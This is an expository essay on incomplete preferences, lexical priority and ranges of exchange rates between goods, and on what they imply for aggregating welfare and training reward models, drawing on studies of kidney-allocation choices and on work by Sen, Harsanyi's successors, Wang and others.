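Disagreement between annotators can produce the same win rates, even when every person has a complete ranking. Suppose half the population prefers A to B by 10 logistic units, the other half prefers B to A by 10, and everyone prefers A+, the improved version of A, to A by 2.94. The pooled win rates are again 50% for A over B, 50% for A+ over B, and 95% for A+ over A. If the units are comparable across people, summing utilities still gives a definite answer, because A+ is better than B by 2.94 on average.

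Asking the same people again would help, because those with firm preferences would repeat their answers, while Carla would reverse her choice between A and B half the time. But Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options looks boundedly rational to an observer who assumes complete preferences. Such an observer would treat Carla's reversals as mistakes about which option is better. If Carla instead remembers her first choice and repeats it, she will appear to have a strong preference.

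Uncertainty alone could explain Carla's answers, even if she answers each question many times. Thurstone's formula includes the correlation between a person's impressions of two options. A and A+ are so alike that anything that affects Carla's impression of one will affect her impression of the other. Suppose these impressions have a correlation of 0.99, her impression of B varies by the same amount but independently, and B is halfway between A and A+ in value. She can then choose A+ over A 95% of the time, but over B only 53% of the time. She would have to compare A+ with B about 2,000 times before we could reliably distinguish 53% from 50%. The pattern is therefore good evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but much weaker evidence that the treatments are incommensurable.

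### Priority without an exchange rate

Some people think that no improvement in style could make up for a dangerous error in medical advice. Philosophers call this trumping, or lexical priority. The second name comes from alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The options are comparable, since one of them is always better, but there is no exchange rate between style and safety.

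The economist Gerard Debreu showed that numbers cannot always represent a ranking that gives one quality strict priority over another. Suppose replies vary in safety and style, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, and style matters only when safety is equal. At every level of safety, the reply with perfect style must score higher than the one with no style, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because a safer reply always scores higher. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety would need a fraction of its own. But there are more levels of safety than fractions, so no set of scores can represent this ranking.

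If safety comes in whole steps, scores can reproduce the ranking, for example by scoring replies as safety + style/1,000, with style still between 0 and 1. But training maximises the average score, so perfect style could outweigh a 0.05% higher chance of losing a step of safety. Giving style a smaller weight lowers the risk it can outweigh, but not to zero.

Benavoli and colleagues instead propose comparing lists of utilities in order, mainly so that an instruction to shut down takes priority over an AI system's other tasks. This does give the first utility priority, but if that utility is an average over uncertain outcomes, even a tiny difference in risk decides the choice, and the second utility almost never matters.

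A model fitted to finite data always ends up with an exchange rate, even if the annotator's rule has none. Suppose an annotator always prefers the reply with fewer dangerous errors and uses style only to break ties. In some pairs, the reply with one fewer error scores 10 points lower on style. In the rest, the replies have the same number of errors and differ by one style point. A weighted-sum reward reproduces every label if it counts an error as worse than losing 10 style points. With a very small penalty on the size of the weights, the fitted ratio is close to 11 to 1, so the model prefers a reply with an extra dangerous error if its style is 12 points better. If the style gap in the first kind of pair had been 100 points, the ratio would have been about 101 to 1. The annotator's rule is the same in both cases, so the exchange rate reflects only the size of the style gaps in the examples.

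People may also have fewer strict priorities than they think. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, analysed 289 people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The participants generally put age before drinking habits, but could still favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious health problem. Two models from the AI company DeepSeek favoured the younger patient regardless of the other differences.

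### Evidence of incomplete preferences

In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) looked for incomplete preferences in choices about money. Participants chose between prospects with known odds and prospects with unknown odds, and about half made choices that conflicted with a standard theory that assumes complete preferences. In a second experiment that tested explanations for these choices, about half of the people who made them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they liked to randomise, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations. Further experiments ruled out mistakes and regret aversion as the cause. This is fairly strong evidence, though it concerns a minority of participants and a kind of uncertainty that Carla's choice does not involve.

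Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles. Normally, someone who declines to choose must still receive something, which affects what they say. The researchers avoided this by estimating each person's preferences from their answers and paying them according to the estimates. In a first draft of the paper, 39% of participants expressed incompleteness, which the researchers could distinguish from indifference. It was about as common with known odds as with unknown odds, so most of it seemed to come from imprecise tastes rather than imprecise beliefs. People who expressed it did so infrequently. But forcing participants to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals, and up to 98% of participants showed indirect signs of incompleteness. The large gap between the direct and indirect figures leaves the true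 rate unclear, but gambles over money should be among the easiest things to compare.

### When people can flip a coin

Moral choices give people other reasons not to decide. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. One group had to choose a patient, and the other could also choose to flip a coin. The table combines the answers to all 15 questions. The "majority patient" is the one with more votes.

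| Group | Votes for the majority patient | Votes for the minority patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | – |
| Allowed to flip a coin (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The majority patient got 83% of the forced votes. In the group that could flip a coin, the share was 89% if we ignore the coin flips and 77% if we count each one as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues rejected both ways of treating indecision. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of those who flipped a coin would have chosen the majority patient when forced. Many of them therefore leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on it.

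In the researchers' example, two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. This doesn't look like incommensurability. They may have thought that one extra drink a week was too small a reason to decide who gets a kidney, or that a coin flip was fairer.

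In a larger study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models of indecision to each person's answers. Among the 106 people who sometimes flipped a coin, a model in which people are indecisive when the patients seem similar fitted best for 29, and one in which they are indecisive when both patients seem deserving fitted best for 22. A model based on conflict between the patients' good and bad attributes, the closest to incommensurability, fitted best for nobody. But that model was crude, because it predicted a decision only when one patient was sufficiently better on every attribute, so this result does not rule out a role for conflict.

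The researchers also fitted these models to the choices of people who could not abstain. A model in which people want to abstain when the patients are similar predicted these choices exactly as well as one in which they want to abstain when the patients are very different. The researchers therefore could not tell from forced choices, even roughly, when people had been indecisive.

### Can an AI system identify a hard choice?

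Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot identify incommensurability. An agent that gives every option a single score always finds one option better or the two equal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that a reward function can represent only goals for which every pair of outcomes is comparable. Another kind of agent lists all the options that no other option beats on every objective. Both options in the Holocaust and cake example would be on this list, so being on it doesn't show that a choice is hard. The list also doesn't distinguish incommensurable options from equally good ones.

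Wang adds that hard choices make preference data unreliable. Someone who chooses a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice through. The recorded choice is the same in each case. Wang thinks an extra answer labelled "incommensurable" would not help much, because annotators would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. Few people could do this reliably, and a small group of experts would not represent the public.

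The argument about single scores is correct, but it applies only to AI systems that represent preferences that way. Benavoli and colleagues let a simulated person keep both options when neither was better on all of that person's utilities. Their method recovered two utility functions from 100 such choices, except for transformations that would leave the choices unchanged. Wang also suggests a similar remedy, in which an agent has several reward models and treats a choice as hard when they disagree.

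The kidney data support Wang's doubts about labels, since people flipped coins for several reasons. Dickerson and colleagues trained language models on such data, using 30 decisions from each of 132 people. The models never flipped a coin before training and often did afterwards, but over 60% of their coin flips came when the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. This is partly because the models' input described the patients but not the person answering, and people are indecisive about different things.

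Nielsen and Rigotti's results are more encouraging, because their participants could express incompleteness in a way the researchers could distinguish from indifference. Annotators may not need to understand incompleteness. They could compare A with B, A+ (a slightly improved A) with A, and A+ with B, and say each time whether one is better or neither is. A developer could then apply the small-improvement test, using a second improvement to check for a threshold. The test would not show whether the cause was incomparability, parity, vagueness or ignorance. It would also need at least three answers from the same person about deliberately constructed replies, which ordinary preference datasets don't contain.

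## Aggregating when goods have no precise exchange rate

Carla may be unable to say whether six years with constant fatigue are better than four years of feeling well, but still be sure that twelve years with fatigue would be better than those four. Her values then rule out some exchange rates between length and quality of life but don't determine a single rate. When all the remaining rates give the same answer, we can still compare options and sometimes add up their effects.

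### A range of rates

Suppose a city is considering some public health rules, and we judge them for now by one resident's values. Let r be the number of units of health that make up for losing one unit of liberty. The resident's values put r anywhere from 0.5 to 2 and go no further. The value of a change is then

health + r × liberty

| Change | Health | Liberty | Value if r = 0.5 | Value if r = 1 | Value if r = 2 | Compared with no change |
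|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | +4 | −3 | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | Undetermined |
| x with an extra unit of health | +5 | −3 | 3.5 | 2 | −1 | Undetermined |
| x′ | +4 | −1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 | Better |
| z | −3 | +3 | −1.5 | 0 | 3 | Undetermined |
| x and z together | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Better |

The rule x′ beats the status quo at every rate, and x does so only if r is below 4/3. Checking the two ends of the range is enough because the value is linear in r. An extra unit of health clearly improves x but doesn't settle whether to adopt it, as in the small-improvement test.

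In the last row, neither x nor z is clearly an improvement on its own, but adopting both gains a unit of health with no loss of liberty. A coin toss between them is worth 0.5 at every exchange rate, so it too is clearly better than the status quo, although neither outcome is. A city that judged each rule separately and accepted only clear improvements would adopt neither and miss this gain.

Robert Aumann published a theory of utility without complete preferences in 1962. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions represents someone's preferences over gambles if those preferences satisfy the standard conditions other than completeness. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If one function is enough, the preferences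 are complete.

If we plot changes in health against changes in liberty, the improvements form a wedge whose two edges correspond to r = 0.5 and r = 2. If the preference were complete, the wedge would widen to half the plane, with one straight edge and one rate. The representing set is unique only in a limited sense. It must include the two functions at the ends of the range, but it can include or omit the functions between them, because the ranking is the same either way.

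One could instead average over the range to get a complete ranking, but the average depends on how we express the rate. Suppose x adds 4 units of health but reduces liberty by 3.5 units. If we treat every r from 0.5 to 2 units of health per unit of liberty as equally likely, the average is 1.25, and x is worth 4 − 4.375 = −0.375 units of health. We could equally well use the inverse rate, in units of liberty per unit of health. It also runs from 0.5 to 2, so if we treat every value as equally likely, it also averages 1.25, and x is worth 5 − 3.5 = +1.5 units of liberty. x is therefore a net loss in the first calculation and a net gain in the second, although both use a uniform distribution over the same range.

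### A range of weights between people

The same method works for comparisons between people. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that economists had considered only full comparability of welfare or none at all, and developed a series of assumptions between the two. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that we can be confident the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we can't match up their utilities exactly.

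We can start with a rough guess at how people's units compare and let the true weights differ from it by enough to make one person's unit worth up to k times another's. Roberts notes that k = 1 gives unit comparability, and that comparability between people disappears as k grows without limit. Sen ranks x above y only if x has the larger sum under every permitted set of weights.

Let G be the total gains from x relative to y, and L the total losses, both measured with the rough guess. The weights least favourable to x make each loser's unit worth k times each gainer's. So x is certain to have the larger sum exactly when

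G > k × L

When Dora gained 3 and Emil and Faye lost 1 each, the ratio of gains to losses was 1.5, so the verdict for x holds only while k is below 1.5. In the headache example, the short reply left Carla worse off by 10 and Ana and Ben better off by 1 each, so the longer reply is better as long as k is below 5. If half a million Romans lost 1 each and Nero gained 1,000, the verdict against the fire would hold until one of Nero's units could be worth 500 of theirs.

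The share of pairs of options that Sen's rule can rank falls quickly when gains and losses are close to balanced. The next table gives this share, assuming that each person's gain from x is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero.

| Largest ratio between two people's weights (k) | 2 people | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 97% | 91% | 71% |
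| 1.5 | 87% | 63% | 11% |
| 2 | 80% | 42% | under 1% |
| 10 | 56% | 3% | almost none |

In a large group with independent gains, total gains and total losses are nearly equal, so even slight uncertainty about the weights leaves most choices undecided. But if 80% of people gain and 20% lose similar amounts, the ratio of total gains to total losses is 4, and the verdict holds until k reaches 4, however large the population. Whether Sen's method is useful therefore depends on how lopsided the choices are. Sen thinks limited comparability is often enough for social decisions. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, gives examples such as moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague. A choice between two competent replies to a question about a headache is less likely to be this one-sided.

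Someone still has to justify a value for k. Pivato argues that people can, to some extent, make the necessary comparisons because they already compare different versions of themselves. Someone who remembers enjoying the piano less as a teenager is comparing two minds, and so is someone deciding whether to undergo psychotherapy. This makes rough comparisons between similar people plausible, but it is weaker support for comparisons between people with little in common.

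The range can vary from choice to choice. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, proposed a procedure that gives people more weight on a pair of options when they feel more strongly about it than some norm. Roberts also mentions assigning probabilities to the possible weights and ranking options by their expected sum. This gives a complete ranking, but someone has to choose the probabilities, and the example with x shows how much the ranking can depend on them.

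### When people's own preferences are incomplete

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that every person, and the planner too, can rank every pair of gambles. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, drop this assumption. They give each person a set of utility functions and give society a set as well. Suppose society ranks one gamble at least as high as another whenever everyone does. Then, under a technical condition, every function in society's set has the form

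θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + constant

where each uᵢ comes from person i's own set and no weight θᵢ is negative. Society still compares weighted sums, but may have to compare several before it can rank two options.

The theorem doesn't determine how many sums society must check. Society could check just one, even if nobody's preferences are complete. For example, a planner could use r = 1 for everyone, with equal weights, and never override a unanimous preference. At the other extreme, society could rank options only when everyone agrees, even if each person's own ranking is complete.

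The weights are even less certain than in Harsanyi's version. Suppose a rule affects Ana and Ben in the same way, and both have rates from 0.5 to 2. A planner who values the rule at health + liberty might be using r = 1 for both people with equal weights. The planner might instead be using r = 0.5 for Ana and r = 2 for Ben while giving Ana twice Ben's weight, since

2 × (health + 0.5 × liberty) + (health + 2 × liberty) = 3 × (health + liberty)

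As in the original theorem, the ranking cannot show whether the planner treats people equally.

The size of the permitted set matters more when ranges combine. For example, a policy might give Ana 4 units of health and take 1 unit of liberty from Ben, which is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of health to him. If Ben's weight can be up to k times Ana's, the policy is certain to be an improvement only when k is below 2. If his exchange rate were known to be exactly 1, k would only have to be below 4. The uncertainty about his rate doubles his largest possible loss, which halves the limit on k.

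Danan and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when people have complete preferences that the data only partly reveal. A developer can therefore use a set of functions without first deciding whether a gap in the ranking comes from people's values or from missing information.

### Where a learned rate comes from

A reward model that combines health and liberty into one score uses a single exchange rate between them. Suppose the model scores replies by a weighted sum of the two goods, and its annotators share a range of exchange rates from 0.5 to 2 units of health per unit of liberty. The annotators judge three trades that each give up one unit of liberty. They always refuse 0.4 units of health in return, always accept 2.5, and choose at random when offered 1.

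As the penalty on large weights shrinks, the fitted rate approaches 1, because only a rate of 1 predicts an even split on the middle trade and near-certain answers on the others. If the middle trade had offered 1.8 units of health, the fitted rate would have approached 1.8. The rate depends on which examples the developer chose, as with the annotator who put safety before style.

The main objection to a single learned score is that it is more precise than the values behind it. People's values narrow the exchange rate between goods to a range, but the reward model contains one rate, which training then applies to every choice. Something other than those values determined the exact number, yet it is easy to mistake for a measurement of what people value because it was learned from their answers. Wang describes a more transparent practice in self-driving cars, whose planning software adds up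 safety, comfort and progress using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios. Nobody claims that those weights are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on Isaiah Berlin to argue that better weights won't solve the problem, because some values have no common measure and so there is no correct weighting to find. Wang imagines ethicists who all agree, with complete certainty, that several weightings are permissible. A system with one fixed weighting still doesn't represent their view. The objection is weaker if choices are hard only because we don't know the true exchange rate, since the fitted rate could then be a poor estimate of it. But the developer would still need evidence that the estimate was good, and in the example the estimate depends entirely on which question is asked.

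An invented exchange rate can also affect the people it is meant to serve. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people towards particular careers or social structures before those people have formed a preference between them. Later data might then seem to confirm the rate because the system helped to produce the preferences being measured.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) starts from a finding by Ge and colleagues that the best-fitting weighted-sum reward can reverse a unanimous preference. This is a worse mistake than choosing one exchange rate from a permitted range, because it contradicts people's values instead of adding to them. The need to use some rate doesn't justify the reversal, since every rate in the permitted range would have preserved that preference.

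### Why a consistent policy needs a rate

A system's decisions still involve an exchange rate even if none is specified. Suppose two clinics use the same system, and giving up one unit of liberty would gain 1.5 units of health at the first and 0.8 at the second. Both trades are undetermined when r can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, so the system may accept or refuse either. If it refuses the first and accepts the second, the clinics together gain 0.8 units of health for one unit of liberty. Reversing both decisions would have gained 1.5 units of health for the same loss of liberty, which is better at every rate.

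To be sure of avoiding such waste, the system must never accept a trade that offers less health than one it refuses. There is then a cutoff, with every accepted trade at or above it and every refused trade at or below it. This cutoff is an exchange rate, even if it is never stated.

Spizzirri accepts a version of this point. A system can keep its objectives separate while describing the options, but to act it must weight them implicitly, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person. An explicit exchange rate at least lets people see what a developer has assumed and argue about it. Many choices also matter too little to justify more effort. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, and an autonomous car would be dangerous if it stopped to consult someone whenever its options were hard to compare.

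Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a related worry about sequences of choices. A system that starts with x plus an extra unit of health might swap it for the status quo, then swap the status quo for x alone. Neither swap is clearly a loss, but together they lose a unit of health. The system can prevent this by keeping a record of the options it has turned down and refusing anything worse. This doesn't require an exchange rate, but it doesn't help the two clinics unless someone considers their choices together.

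The argument from waste is convincing where the losses and gains are interchangeable. It shows that a consistent system needs a cutoff, but not which one. Cutoffs of 1 and 1.8 both avoid waste, and neither measures the residents' values better. The argument also assumes that a unit of liberty at one clinic is the same good as a unit at the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to set exchange rates within a context but not for life as a whole. Someone with that view might accept some apparent waste between a hospital and a school, because freedom from medical surveillance and freedom to choose a curriculum are different things.

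### Accuracy, authority and justification

Someone who calls a learned exchange rate illegitimate may mean that it misdescribes people's values, that those affected never authorised it, or that nobody could justify it to them.

We can rule out some rates as inaccurate. With r = 3, a system would refuse to give up one unit of liberty for 2.5 units of health, a trade that everyone in the example accepts. But if people's values allow both 1 and 1.8, neither rate is more accurate than the other. A developer may then have good reason to use a rate of 1, but would be wrong to say that the data show the rate to be 1.

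Where accuracy doesn't determine the exchange rate r, someone with the authority to do so can choose it. Residents could vote on r, or elect someone to set it. A vote on a single number may avoid majority cycles, because if everyone has a favourite rate and prefers rates closer to it, the median favourite beats any other rate in a head-to-head vote. Paid annotators don't have this authority merely because they supplied the labels. An authorised rate could still be bad for welfare. Sen notes that voting leaves out people who don't take part. A majority could also authorise a rate that ruins a few people.

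Justifying a rate to each person is more demanding. If Ana's values allow rates from 0.5 to 2 and Ben's allow 1.5 to 3, a planner can appeal to both people's values to defend any rate from 1.5 to 2. If Ben's range started at 2.5, no rate would fit both, and the planner would have to appeal to something else, such as a fair procedure. People's existing preferences may also be a poor basis for a justification. Sen points out that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little, so a rate that matched their preferences exactly could still treat them unfairly.

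These standards work best together. Evidence about people's values should rule out exchange rates that contradict those values, and someone with authority should choose among the rest and be able to explain the choice to those who lose by it. Wang describes research on liver transplants that divides the work in roughly this way. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for how far a donated liver should travel, showed which could be improved on one measure without doing worse on another, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Each remaining rule implies a trade-off between deaths, distance and fairness across regions, but the researchers did not present any of these trade-offs as a finding.

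### Keeping the goods separate

A developer can train a reward model to output several numbers instead of one, such as separate scores for health and liberty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such vector-valued rewards, along with utilities that are intervals instead of single numbers. They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by each of their values, combine those evaluations where they can, and then act on a ranking that may be incomplete. Such a model would record both the trade-offs people make and the ones they decline to make.

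Separate scores alone leave many pairs of options unranked. If two options differ at random on two unrelated goods, half of the time one is better on both. With ten goods, one is better on all of them only about once in 500 pairs. A useful system also needs limits on the exchange rates, which someone has to find or choose.

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that learns a score for each value and then a function that combines them, such as 2x + y. According to the paper, the result depends on the units. If a developer measures x in months instead of years, the weight on x has to fall from 2 to 1/6 to keep the same trade-off, so the weight alone doesn't show how much anyone cares about x. The method also assumes that people broadly agree about what each value means.

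Strict priority avoids finite exchange rates, but the first good then determines almost every choice, as we saw with the ordered lists of utilities that Benavoli and colleagues propose for a single person. If we added up welfare this way across many people, the smallest loss of the first good to one person would outweigh any loss of the second good to everybody else. That might be acceptable for a few basic protections, but not as a general way to add up welfare.

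### Abstaining when reward models disagree

Wang proposes a group of reward models, each representing one permissible way to trade off the objectives. The system acts only when all the models agree. Wang borrows the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members rank the options differently.

In the city example, two models would be enough, one with r = 0.5 and the other with r = 2. They would agree on x′ but disagree about x. Planning for the worst case would reject x because it could be worth −2, whereas using the group of models leaves adopting x and keeping things as they are equally open.

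Developers have to build the range of exchange rates into the models deliberately. They often train several copies of a model on the same labels and use disagreement among the copies as a sign of uncertainty. But if the only undetermined trade in the data offered 1.8 units of health, all the copies could learn a rate close to 1.8 and agree about almost everything. Their agreement would show only that the fit was stable, not that people's values required that rate. A developer would do better to ask annotators which trades they would clearly accept and which they would clearly refuse, then set the models' exchange rates at the edges of the gap between them.

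To sum welfare across people, the group of models would have to vary the weights on different people as well as the exchange rates between goods. The earlier table suggests that, with 100 people, independent gains and twofold uncertainty about people's weights, the group would then abstain on more than 99% of choices.

### Referring choices to people or to norms

When the models disagree, the system can hand the choice to a person. If it makes a million choices a day and abstains on 1% of them, people must settle 10,000 a day. Unless they follow a common policy, they may also settle similar cases differently and recreate the waste at the two clinics. Referral therefore suits rare, slow and important decisions, such as choosing a rule for allocating livers, better than a chatbot's individual replies. It also adds legitimacy only if the person has some authority over the outcome. Referring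 the choice to an anonymous contractor doesn't give the people affected a say.

Wang considers two alternatives. The system could choose at random. This takes few resources and is sometimes fair, but it weakens the link between the system's reasons and its actions. The system could also revise its own objectives until it had a preference, as people sometimes do after thinking about a hard choice. Wang knows of no technology that does this as autonomously as people do, and warns that a system able to change its own goals might adopt ones that conflict with ours.

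Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that, instead of summing preferences, an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. A health assistant might have a rule to mention the warning signs of serious illness whenever a symptom could indicate one. The assistant would then give Carla the longer reply without estimating how many saved minutes would make up for her loss.

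Wang objects that such norms can conflict just as preferences can. An assistant that ought to inform people fully and also avoid alarming them needlessly still has to decide how much to say about a rare but fatal cause of headaches. Spizzirri similarly says that instructing an assistant to be helpful and harmless does not resolve the conflict between the two.

The objection shows that norms don't eliminate hard choices, but norms can make those choices rarer. The rule about warning signs settles the headache case, and the people who agreed to it could add another about how likely a fatal cause must be before the assistant mentions it. If they set the threshold at one in 10,000, they would knowingly be choosing an exchange rate between needless alarm and missed illness, and they could change it if too many people were frightened or too many illnesses went unnoticed.
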